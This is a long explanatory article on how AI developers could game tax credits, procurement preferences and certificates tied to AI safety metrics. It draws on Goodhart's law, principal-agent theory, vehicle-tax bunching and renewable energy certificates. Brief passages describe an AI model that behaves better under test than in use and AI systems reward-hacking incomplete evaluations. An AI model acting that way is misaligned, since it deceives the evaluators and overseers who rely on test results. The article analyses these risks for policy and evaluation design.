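# How Companies Could Game Tax Credits and Procurement Preferences Tied to AI Safety Metrics

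## Proposals to reward AI companies for safety

A conditional incentive is a benefit, such as a tax credit or a preference in government purchasing, that a company receives only if it meets a stated condition. Governments use these incentives to encourage activities such as renewable energy production and industrial research. Since 2025, several American advocates and legal scholars have proposed using them for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. A developer that spent more on safety research, or whose product earned a safety certificate, would pay less tax or get preference for government contracts.

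A government cannot observe safety directly, so it relies on a spending figure, a test score or a certificate, and a company can often produce one of those without making its systems any safer. This problem has a long history in other fields but almost none in AI, because hardly any of the proposals have become law.

### How an incentive differs from a rule

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 mandates that large AI developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Fines penalize companies for breaking such rules. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company that fails to tell users that a service runs on AI can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act*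 (2024). Liability applies later, after someone has been harmed and a court decides who pays.

A company that ignores a conditional incentive loses only the reward, so the companies that apply will be those for which meeting the condition costs less than the reward is worth. Some of them will have done something new because of the incentive. Others would have met the condition anyway, or have found a cheap way to appear to meet it.

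Suppose a government offers a tax credit to any developer whose AI model refuses at least 90% of a fixed list of dangerous requests. The refusal rate is the safety metric, a term that covers any number or pass mark used as evidence that an AI system or its developer is safe, including spending totals and certificates. Gaming means meeting the wording of a condition while doing little or nothing for its purpose. For example, the developer could train its model to refuse the exact requests on the list but still answer them when they are reworded. Gaming may be legal. The 90% mark is a threshold, a cut-off at which a company gains or loses the whole reward, so a developer whose model refuses 89% of the requests gets no credit.

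If the government paid for improvement instead, it would need a baseline to measure from, such as the 70% of requests that the model refused last year. It would also want to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the incentive. If the developer's business customers had already insisted on 95%, for example, the improvement would lack additionality, because the developer would have made it anyway, and the government would have paid for it unnecessarily.

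### What the proposals would pay for

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo that the advocacy group put out in March 2025, would mostly pay for spending. Developers would get a tax credit worth 25% of what they invest in AI security research and responsible development. (A credit comes off the tax bill itself, dollar for dollar, whereas a deduction only reduces the income on which a company pays tax.) Research in eight areas would qualify:

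- governance, including oversight and risk management
- security against attackers and unauthorised access
- safety, which here means robustness and fail-safes
- bias and fairness
- alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with human values
- transparency
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration

The list is broad enough to cover some ordinary product development. For a company that sells AI to offices, this includes research on privacy or on how people work with AI.

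To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it had the year before and publish the findings, with redactions where needed for security. It would also have to maintain a public safety framework covering risk assessment, incident response and human oversight, among other things. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, with the option of consulting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The credit would expire after ten years. None of these terms depends on how any AI system behaves, so a developer could meet them all in a year when its newest model was more dangerous than the last.

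The group's own explainer, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, uses the example of a fictional developer called Matrix, with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying spending. Haykel takes a quarter of the $40 million, which rewards all of Matrix's safety spending and not just the increase, but then treats the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, about a fifth of what a true credit would. For developers that lose money, and so may owe no tax, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable. The explainer also mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish working safety frameworks. The framework condition might have changed very little for those three.

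*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 *SMU Law Review* article by University of Alabama law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, goes further. It proposes combining a credit for safety research with incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. It also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers (a clawback, or "recapture" in tax law) and spending the money on public safety work.

According to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of the article, qualifying spending in that draft included staff training in secure design, alignment research, testing against malicious attacks, and interpretability (methods for working out why a model produces a given output). Individuals and businesses would get a credit for buying systems that met standards such as those of NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. Developers whose systems caused foreseeable harm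 would pay a tax surcharge, and after a significant safety failure they would lose the benefits they had already received. The developer's credit would therefore depend on spending, the buyer's credit would depend on a certificate, and whether the developer kept its benefits would depend on what happened after release.

In *Catalytic Regulation* (April 2026), Arbel keeps both credits and adds incentives through government purchasing and public honours. The buyers' credit might be worth 10% on each token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies commonly bill. An "AI Safety Charter" would give firms that demonstrate safety leadership priority consideration in federal procurement, faster security clearances, streamlined compliance and access to government datasets. A presidential medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year, and an attestation body would keep a public leaderboard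 of who solved recognised safety challenges first. Arbel admits that comprehensive criteria for certifying AI systems may not exist yet, and proposes starting with common-sense requirements and revising them once or twice a year.

### The case for incentives

Much of the appeal of these proposals is political. Arbel argues that tax credits and purchasing preferences neither impose compliance costs nor slow development, so they suit a federal government that sees AI as a race with China. When Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying to put its tax credit into the 2025 budget bill, Axios reported that Republicans had almost no interest in new regulation of the industry and judged that lawmakers would find financial incentives easier to accept.

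That argument is now slightly dated. Rewards may still be the easiest measure to get through Congress, but they are no longer the only option. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, and Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

The economic argument is stronger. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI labs' spending on capabilities exceeds their spending on safety by a factor of somewhere between ten and several hundred. Labs keep the profits from powerful systems, while the public carries much of the risk of a catastrophe, so a lab that considers only its own returns will spend too little on safety. Competition can make the problem worse. The Harris School of Public Policy describes an economic model in which rival developers must divide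 their resources between moving faster and making their systems safer.

The standard example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had then secured. According to Arbel, the company later gave the team 1% to 2%, and it disbanded the team within a year of the announcement.

The tax code also already subsidises spending on AI infrastructure. *The Tax Code Already Has An AI Policy*, a November 2026 analysis from the Tax Policy Center, puts the tax rate at minus 46% on computing equipment that the largest data-centre companies buy with borrowed money. Five of those companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital in 2026. A 25% credit on a safety budget in the tens of millions looks small by comparison. Arbel replies that the credit does not need to compete with a lab's total budget, only to sway a research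 director who is deciding where to put the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. That is a reasonable answer if the team would have gone somewhere else without the credit.

Both works cite the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as a precedent. It gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel points out that the companies were not short of money. The credit changed where they put the next dollar, and hundreds of approved drugs followed. This is good precedent for the idea that a tax credit can redirect rich companies, but it is weaker for safety. The count of approved drugs is meaningful because a regulator can refuse a drug, and AI safety research has no comparable test. According to Narotzki, the professors acknowledged this difference in their draft and answered that waiting for perfect measurement would only favour capability work. The number of approvals also does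 not show how many drugs resulted from the credit, since companies would presumably have developed some of them without it.

Arbel also thinks incentives are useful now because nobody knows enough to write good mandates. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt that regulators could require. Subsidies could pay for the research and tests that regulators would later use to write standards. But the same lack of knowledge will make it hard for officials to decide what to reward.

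### Why Arbel expects little gaming

Arbel concedes that it is hard to tell safety work from general capability development. Scores on many safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, rise as models become more capable, whether or not anyone worked on safety. The essay still plays down the danger, arguing that labs already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research "would be economically irrational", especially given the likely damage to a lab's reputation.

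This addresses the worry about a company that moves money from one kind of research to another. Without moving any money, though, a company could still easily relabel research it was already doing as "safety" in its accounts.

Arbel considers prestige safer still, because a lab cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a public leaderboard or win its peers' respect, whereas companies can in principle game a tax credit. The essay cites two American programmes as evidence that honours work. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award carries no cash prize, yet an analysis for NIST estimated its benefits at about 820 times its cost. Worksites in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Voluntary Protection Programs receive a flag and a listing on the agency's website, and their injury rates are roughly 50% below their industries' averages.

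Both figures call for caution. NIST, which runs the Baldrige award, commissioned the evaluation of it. The top tier of the workplace scheme admits only sites whose injury rates are already below average, so part of that 50% existed before they joined. If the leaderboard ranked labs by safety benchmarks, the most capable lab might come first for reasons that have little to do with safety, which is the problem Arbel raises about such benchmarks.

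Finally, Arbel argues that the whole package has "positive expected value, with little downside", since the measures are cheap and compatible with every other kind of regulation. However, Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, models a subsidy to one of several competing developers and finds that it can often be harmful if the recipient is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious often improves safety. Although this result comes from a model and not a real programme, it is enough to show that the claim of "little downside" needs evidence. A misleading certificate could also do harm if it made buyers less careful.

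### What is law now

No country appears to have enacted a tax benefit that depends on an AI safety test or audit. In September 2025, forecasters began estimating the chance that the U.S. or UK would enact one, in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025). No such bill had moved beyond the proposal stage in either country at that time, and the question stays open until 2029.

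The July 2025 budget law, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped to use, contained no AI safety credit. It did let companies once again deduct their domestic research costs in full, as APS News' *Congress passes reconciliation bill, with impacts for R&D* (2025) reported. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) describes a federal bill from February 2026 that would give businesses a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on training their staff in AI.

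California came close to offering another kind of reward, protection in court. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explained that Fathom, a non-profit, promoted a scheme in which companies would volunteer for certification by an independent body and get some legal protection in return. The state's bill began that way. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), described the protection as civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI. One of the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) included a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

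Legislators later dropped that protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps verification voluntary and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The law offers no tax benefit or purchasing preference.

South Korea is the exception, at least for purchasing. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, singles out "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes systems for medical devices, hiring and loan decisions in this category. Businesses that build such AI into their products must try to assess beforehand how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Government buyers must give priority to products whose AI has been assessed. Shin & Kim advised companies that wanted the preference to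 start preparing for assessment and certification.

As the firm describes it, the priority depends on whether an assessment took place, whatever the result. The priority is less than a year old, so it has little track record. A separate South Korean preference, due to start on 21 July 2026, has nothing to do with safety. Under the draft decree described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), an industry association would confirm only that a product really uses AI.

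Any account of how companies would game an AI safety incentive is mostly a forecast, and the evidence for it has to come from fields where governments have paid for measured results long enough for researchers to check the results. The forecast also depends on what the government rewards.

| What the reward depends on | Example | Gaming it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The 25% credit of Americans for Responsible Innovation | Relabelling existing research as safety research |
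| Process | A public safety framework; South Korea's impact assessment | Producing the document and changing nothing else |
| Score | A leaderboard like Arbel's, if it ranked benchmark results | Training for the test, or building a model that behaves better under test than in use |
| Certificate | The buyers' credit of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | Choosing a lenient assessor, or certifying one version and selling another |
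| Outcome | Clawback after a safety failure | Hiding or disputing incidents; where the reward is for improvement, inflating the baseline |

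## Why paying for a measure weakens the measure

Economists had explained this kind of gaming in general terms decades before anyone proposed a tax credit for AI safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example was an American dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters thought the bonus would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would drill whatever was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A footnote mentions a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her classes answers to the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

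### The multitask model

The model has a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work. Under an AI safety incentive, the government is the principal and the developer is the agent. The agent divides its effort among *n* tasks, written *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). The effort costs the agent *C*(*t*) and is worth *B*(*t*) to the principal. The principal cannot see the effort, so it relies on a measurement *x*, which in the simplest version is effort plus random error. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum *β* plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of *x*.

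Suppose a developer has two tasks. The first, *t*₁, is work that raises its score on an official safety test. The second, *t*₂, is safety work that the test misses, such as investigating strange behaviour for which nobody has written a benchmark. Only the first earns a bonus. If the developer does some of both, the best bonus rate is:

*α*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

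*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of each kind of work. The terms in *C* describe how the cost of one more unit changes as the developer does more of the same task (*C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂) or more of the other one (*C*₁₂). The second bracket accounts for risk. The bonus should be smaller when the score is noisier (*σ*₁²) or the developer dislikes risk more (*r*).

The first bracket accounts for neglect. *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the developer drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an extra hour spent on the score displaces half an hour of other safety work, and that other work is worth twice as much per hour, the bracket equals zero and the government should pay no bonus, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

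The bonus should be larger if the two kinds of work support each other, which makes *C*₁₂ negative. For example, a tool for inspecting a model's internals might raise the test score and also expose problems that the test misses. The right size for the bonus therefore depends on whether a developer's safety tasks compete with one another. They probably do when the same engineers and chips have to cover both.

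Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case, in which effort is fully interchangeable between tasks, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the builder's effort into speed, so the best contract pays a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. The paper's best-known conclusion is that weak incentives, or none, can be best when important work cannot be measured.

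The conclusion assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. If a developer would do no safety work unless paid for it, a strong incentive can't displace any unmeasured work, so the argument for a weak incentive no longer holds. The assumption looks plausible for the largest AI companies, since several already publish safety frameworks without a tax credit.

In the model, it can also help to give the easily measured tasks to one worker on a strong bonus and the rest to another on fixed pay. A government could similarly reserve its test-based reward for problems it can measure well and fund the remaining safety research through grants to separate institutes.

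*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI benchmarks, with the benchmark's designer as the principal and an AI lab as the agent. Most benchmarks average their questions equally, so a lab gains as much from an easy point as from an important one. For a single question, the best weight is *xw*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the value of improvement, *x* measures how easily effort produces it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the lab's dislike of risk. When Haupt and colleagues examined a standard set of questions using small models, the easiest way to improve about half of them was supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Equal weights would encourage labs to focus on whatever that method can fix. The researchers valued each question by what workers wanted from AI and left safety out, so their study shows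 how to audit a benchmark but gives little guidance on which safety tests deserve more weight.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the AI system itself as the agent. They prove that a system trained against an incomplete evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits. They expect the gap to widen as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of behaviour it covers will shrink towards zero.

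### Goodhart's law

The same idea is better known as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

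*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four problems that the law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a score equals true safety plus random error, the models with the highest scores will tend to be both safer and luckier than average. Suppose a government gives a prize to the highest-scoring of 50 models, and luck accounts for half the variation in scores. A winner that scored 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points safer than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest type of failure to beat, because a buyer can discount high scores. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that discounting can fail when a few errors are enormous. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality,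 true quality is lower at the highest scores. A safety test might produce such an error if a broken model returned blank answers and got full marks for refusing every dangerous request.

Extremal failure happens when a company pushes a score beyond the range in which it tracked safety. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate might go with greater safety. But a model pushed to a 99.9% refusal rate might also refuse to help a security team fix a dangerous flaw in the team's own software.

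In the causal type, the measure and the goal were correlated for a reason that the reward does not change. Suppose developers with long safety frameworks have fewer accidents because large safety teams write longer frameworks and also prevent more accidents. If a government pays for long frameworks, developers will write longer ones without hiring more safety staff.

Those three can occur when everyone is honest. The adversarial type needs someone whose aims differ from the government's, such as a developer that trains its model on the test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. The bounty gave the breeders a new aim, even if they were not hostile to the British, and breeding was the cheapest way to achieve it. A tax credit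 likewise gives a company the new aim of a high score, in addition to the aims it already had.

AI may speed this up. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that people usually have to work out how to beat a test, whereas benchmark results can feed directly into an AI model's training. They conclude that every metric will decay under enough pressure, and they want each major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works.

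### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a government offers $50 million to any AI developer whose model scores at least 80 on a safety test. One firm's model scores 70. The firm can raise the score with real safety work at $4 million a point, or with work that improves only the score at $1 million a point. It cares only about money and runs no risk of getting caught.

| How the firm gains 10 points | Cost | Profit after the $50 million reward | Real improvement |
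|---|---|---|---|
| Real work at $4 million a point | $40 million | $10 million | 10 points |
| Score-only work at $1 million a point | $10 million | $40 million | None |
| Real work at $6 million a point | $60 million | Loss of $10 million | 10 points, but the firm would not do it |

The reward is large enough to make real safety improvements profitable, but the firm games the test because gaming earns four times as much. The government spends $50 million and gets a higher score without the improvements.

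If real work instead cost $6 million a point, gaming would still earn the firm $40 million. If the government somehow made the test impossible to game, the firm would have to spend $60 million to win $50 million, and it would not bother. The government would then pay nothing and get no improvement in safety. Officials might blame the new test for driving applicants away, although the earlier applicants had not been making anything safer. To get a real improvement, the government would need a sound test and a reward of more than $60 million.

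A smaller reward does not help much here. At the original price of $4 million a point, cutting the reward to $30 million would make real work unprofitable, while gaming would still yield a $20 million profit. The government would have to cut the reward below $10 million to stop the gaming. In the builder's case, a flat fee protected valuable work that the builder was willing to do anyway, but the invented case has no such work, so a smaller reward only saves public money.

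Gaming also lets firms that start further behind qualify. At $4 million a point, real work is worthwhile only for a firm within 12.5 points of the threshold. A firm that scores 60 would have to spend $80 million on real work to win $50 million, but it could reach 80 by gaming for $20 million. The developers with the least safe models may therefore have the most use for score-only work.

### Why companies stop just above the line

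In the example, a firm with a score of 79 would pay up to $50 million for one more point. A firm at 80 would pay nothing for another, and a firm at 40 might not try to reach 80. This causes bunching, where unusually many companies score just above a threshold and unusually few score just below it.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from car makers. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as fuel economy falls below a series of cut-offs. Under the rates in force since 1991, a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon incurs a tax of $4,500, and a car rated at 14.4 incurs $5,400. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) uses Internal Revenue Service records of every vehicle subject to the tax from 1980 to 2009, along with fuel-economy test results from the Environmental Protection Agency. If manufacturers had ignored the cut-offs, about as many models should have landed just above them as just below.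 From 1991 to 2009, 150 models only just qualified for a lower tax, and 99 missed by a tenth of a mile per gallon. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The effect was stronger at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax stops and a manufacturer saves $1,000 a car. Based on the rest of the distribution, Sallee and Slemrod expected 57% of the cars within one mile per gallon of that line to be above it, but 82% were. They found no bunching among light trucks, which are exempt, or among cars too efficient to owe the tax, so an engineering quirk is an unlikely explanation.

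Sallee and Slemrod checked this in Canada, where the government announced a set of taxes and rebates with new cut-offs in March 2007, apparently to the industry's surprise. They compared the 2007 and 2008 versions of the same vehicles. Among those that had been close to a better bracket and whose fuel economy then changed, 26 ended up at or just past the cut-off and only 3 just short of it.

Manufacturers could make these small gains late in development by fitting lighter parts, using low-friction lubricants or adding panels to smooth the flow of air under the car. Such changes do save fuel, so bunching shows that companies know the threshold and aim for it, but it doesn't prove that they cheat. If AI developers bunched just above 80 on a safety test, nobody could tell from the scores alone how many had done real safety work.

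Even honest bunching can waste money. The tax averaged about $800 for each mile per gallon, but a car that fell a tenth of a mile per gallon short of an average cut-off could save $800 by gaining that tenth, a rate of $8,000 per mile per gallon. Manufacturers therefore had reason to make some expensive improvements near the cut-offs and ignore cheap ones elsewhere. Assuming $800 was the true social value of one mile per gallon, Sallee and Slemrod estimated that the late adjustments caused a net loss of $10.50 per car in the taxed range. A smooth tax with no cut-offs would have produced a gain of $2.70.

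Thresholds are simple to administer and easy to notice. Sallee and Slemrod also cite a 1985 simulation by Blinder and Rosen, in which a single cut-off sometimes beat a smooth subsidy because it spent less on people who would have acted anyway. A smooth reward would not stop gaming in the invented case, either. If the government paid $5 million for each point, the firm would net $1 million a point from real work and $4 million a point from work that only raised its score.

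Bunching can also occur without a tax. American fuel-economy labels round to whole numbers. Of 464 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors models whose city fuel economy was close to a rounding point, 296 fell on the side that rounds up. A safety label with letter grades would create similar cut-offs even if no money depended on it directly.

### Hidden tests that keep changing

Keeping the test questions secret deals with contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, shows that secrecy is not enough. A developer that has never seen the questions may still know that the test covers, say, requests in English for help with biological weapons. It can then concentrate on those requests and neglect other languages and dangers. The score accurately measures how the model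 handles the tested requests, but those are only part of what matters.

Their model is a game between an evaluator and a developer. The game involves a large set of tasks, each with some importance to society, and each side knows about only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will score AI models and how it will choose the tasks. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants good performance across all the tasks, including those it does not know about, while the developer cares only about its score.

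Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator commits to a fixed, public set of tasks that leaves some tasks out, the developer's best choice can fall short of what society would want. They suppose that a model the test does not favour is the best at some important task outside the test. The developer then has no reason to build that model. The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often or how badly real tests do.

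Their remedy begins with the evaluator picking one task at random from those it knows and hiding the choice until the developer has finished. A developer that cannot predict the task does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. This can encourage work on dangers the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer knows about them and suspects that the evaluator does too. The loss to society is at most 4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*), where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any task and TV is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Here *μ* is how much each task matters to society and *π* is how likely the developer thinks it is to appear. The loss is zero if *μ* and *π* match.

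A test with one task is very noisy, though. Using more tasks makes the score steadier, but the developer also learns more from each round about what the evaluator tends to ask. With *k* tasks in each round, the upper limit on the loss after *t* rounds is 4*Bkt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks in the universe. If there are 400 tasks and each round uses ten, the limit reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds.

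The second part of the remedy is therefore to keep correcting the pool of tasks. The evaluator looks for gaps using incident reports, coverage audits and comparisons of how models rank on different subsets of the test, then adds tasks to fill them. The developer still learns what is on the test, but the test gets closer to measuring what matters. The faster the evaluator corrects the pool, the more tasks it can safely reveal.

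Truong and colleagues tested this with a simulation built from the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. They gave the simulated evaluator tasks covering four of eight underlying skills. When the evaluator never updated its pool of tasks, the developer's choices moved steadily away from the social ideal over 200 rounds. When it did update the pool, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which they note is how many benchmarks operate by default.

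No real developer took part, and the theory depends on what developers believe about the test, which is hard to observe. It also assumes that a higher score on a task reflects real improvement at that task, so the model covers narrow preparation but not the score-only work in the invented example.

Keeping the tests secret would be awkward for a tax credit, because companies need to know in advance what they must do to qualify, and outsiders have more difficulty auditing private tests. Updating the tests regularly may also be difficult. HELM, a well-known public collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds of new ones every year.

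## Paying for what would have happened anyway: renewable energy certificates

A government can waste money even when its test is secret, current and accurate, because the company that passes might have done the same work without a reward. This is called the problem of additionality, and it has affected the market for renewable energy certificates (RECs) for years. A REC is a tradable record that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, about as much as an American home uses in a month. Many companies buy RECs to show progress towards a public climate target, so their reward is a better reputation rather than a tax credit. The same problem arises because a REC proves that the electricity was generated, but not that the buyer helped bring that about.

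### From the power plant to the emissions report

When a wind farm, solar plant or dam delivers a megawatt-hour to the grid, an electronic registry issues the owner one renewable energy certificate (REC) with a unique number. The certificate records where the plant is, what kind of energy it uses, when it was built and when it generated the power. Texas launched the first American registry in 2001, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency now counts nine main ones (EPA, 2025).

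The owner can sell the REC together with the electricity or separately ("unbundled"), and it may pass through several brokers. EPA's *Energy Attribute Tracking Systems* compares these transfers to online banking. A REC sits in one account at a time, which makes it hard to sell the same megawatt-hour twice. The last buyer, or a supplier acting for it, retires the REC. After that, nobody can trade it, and the buyer can claim to have used the renewable power.

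A system like this is necessary because electricity from a shared grid can't be traced to its source. EPA's *Renewable Energy Certificates (RECs)* states that customers must use the certificates to back up a claim to renewable power. Jena's *Voluntary Energy Markets* (2025) reports that American customers voluntarily bought about 315 million megawatt-hours of renewable electricity in 2024, or 8% of all retail electricity sales.

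The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a non-profit in Washington, writes the rules for turning these purchases into an emissions report. Almost half of the companies in the Global Fortune 500 have net-zero targets that rely on its standards, Fortune (2026) reported. The Protocol uses the name "Scope 2" for emissions from the electricity, heat, steam and cooling that a company buys. Under its 2015 guidance, a company has to report its electricity emissions in two ways, which Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) set out as formulas. In slightly simplified form:

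Location-based emissions = *C* × *a*

Market-based emissions = (*C* − *R*) × *r*

*C* is the electricity the company uses, and *R* is the part it covers with RECs, which normally counts as zero emissions. The average emission rate of the local grid is *a*. The residual rate, *r*, is the emission rate of the grid's electricity excluding renewable power that somebody has already claimed.

Suppose a factory uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and has a residual rate of 0.5 tonnes. In the second year, the factory buys 600 RECs from a distant wind farm and changes nothing else.

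| | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no RECs | 400 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Year 2, 600 RECs | 400 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The factory can now report a 60% cut. At the Texas price of $2.10 per REC in August 2025, the cut would have cost it $1,260. The factory must publish both emissions figures, but under the Protocol it can use either one to set a target and track progress.

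In theory, the residual rate keeps total reported emissions correct, since customers without RECs have to report the emissions that REC buyers no longer do. This rate can be much higher than the grid average. Norway's grid emitted an average of 7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2022, but its residual rate was 502 grams. In practice, companies that cannot find a residual rate often use the average, so two customers take credit for the same clean power.

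### Why a cheap certificate rarely builds anything

The owner of an old dam has already paid for it and will run it whether or not anyone buys the certificates, so any REC income is a windfall. Much of the European market works this way, at least in the years with detailed records. In 2017, 90% of the certificates that suppliers used in Germany came from hydropower and 83% came from plants more than 20 years old, according to Langer and Brander (2024). Nearly half came from Norway.

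REC income could affect whether a new wind farm gets built, but only if the project is very close to breaking even. Suppose a developer needs $49 per megawatt-hour to go ahead and a REC sells for $2. If the power sells for $40, the extra $2 is not enough, and if it sells for $52, the developer will build anyway. The REC changes the decision only when the power price is between $47 and $49.

Those numbers are close to real ones. pv magazine gives $49 as the price of a solar contract in Texas, the cheapest of the American regions it lists. *Interest in future vintages grows in US voluntary REC market* (Barraza and Sequera, 2025) puts Texas RECs at $1.38 to $2.35, depending on the year of generation. The American wholesale price of a REC fell from $1.20 in 2010 to less than $0.35 in 2016, according to EPA. In Europe, almost all the certificates that Langer and Brander examined cost less than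 €3, while wholesale electricity in Germany cost about €70 in 2024.

Langer and Brander also compare the cost of renewable and gas-fired plants over time. In 2009, wind and solar were more expensive than gas, by much more than €3, so certificates could not have closed the gap. Onshore wind became the cheapest source of electricity in 2011 and large solar plants did in 2015, after which most projects did not need certificates.

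Buying RECs can still have some effect. Andrea Coon, who directs a registry for the western United States, told Barraza and Sequera that developers seeking finance have traditionally counted REC sales among a project's benefits. Some projects must have been within a dollar or two of viability. Prices can also rise, as they did in Britain, from about £0.20 before 2019 to between £4 and £7 by 2023. But one trader described the American voluntary market as oversupplied for years, and new demand does little to raise the price when buyers can draw on a large stock of existing plants.

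Under a long-term contract called a power purchase agreement, by contrast, a company commits to buying a project's output, usually before construction, and takes on the risk that electricity prices will fall. This makes the project more attractive to investors, as the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Hourly Matching Claims for Scope 2 Reporting* explains. The company also receives the project's RECs.

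Langer and Brander illustrate the difference with a company that uses 200 megawatt-hours and initially reports 200 tonnes of emissions under the location-based method. When it contracts for 100 megawatt-hours from a new plant, the whole grid becomes cleaner and the company's location-based figure falls to 178 tonnes. When it also buys 50 RECs from existing plants, that figure stays at 178. The market-based figure falls both times. The market-based method gives the same credit for a megawatt-hour from a new plant as for one from an existing plant, so a company that cares only about its report will buy whichever is cheaper.

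### Taking the certificates out of the accounts

In 2022, Anders Bjørn and three co-authors estimated how much of companies' reported progress depended on this. They studied 115 companies whose targets had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership that checks corporate climate goals against the Paris Agreement. According to Newswise, the data on emissions, energy use and REC purchases came from the companies' own submissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project.

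Between 2015 and 2019 the companies reported a combined 31% fall in their Scope 2 emissions, which would have put them on a path consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. When the researchers recalculated the totals without the RECs, counting the electricity the RECs covered at the grid's emission rate instead of zero, the fall shrank to about 10%. Over the same four years the companies raised the share of their purchased energy covered by RECs from 8% to 27%, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. If this continued, Bjørn expected the companies to report annual cuts of 7.2% while actually achieving 3.6%.

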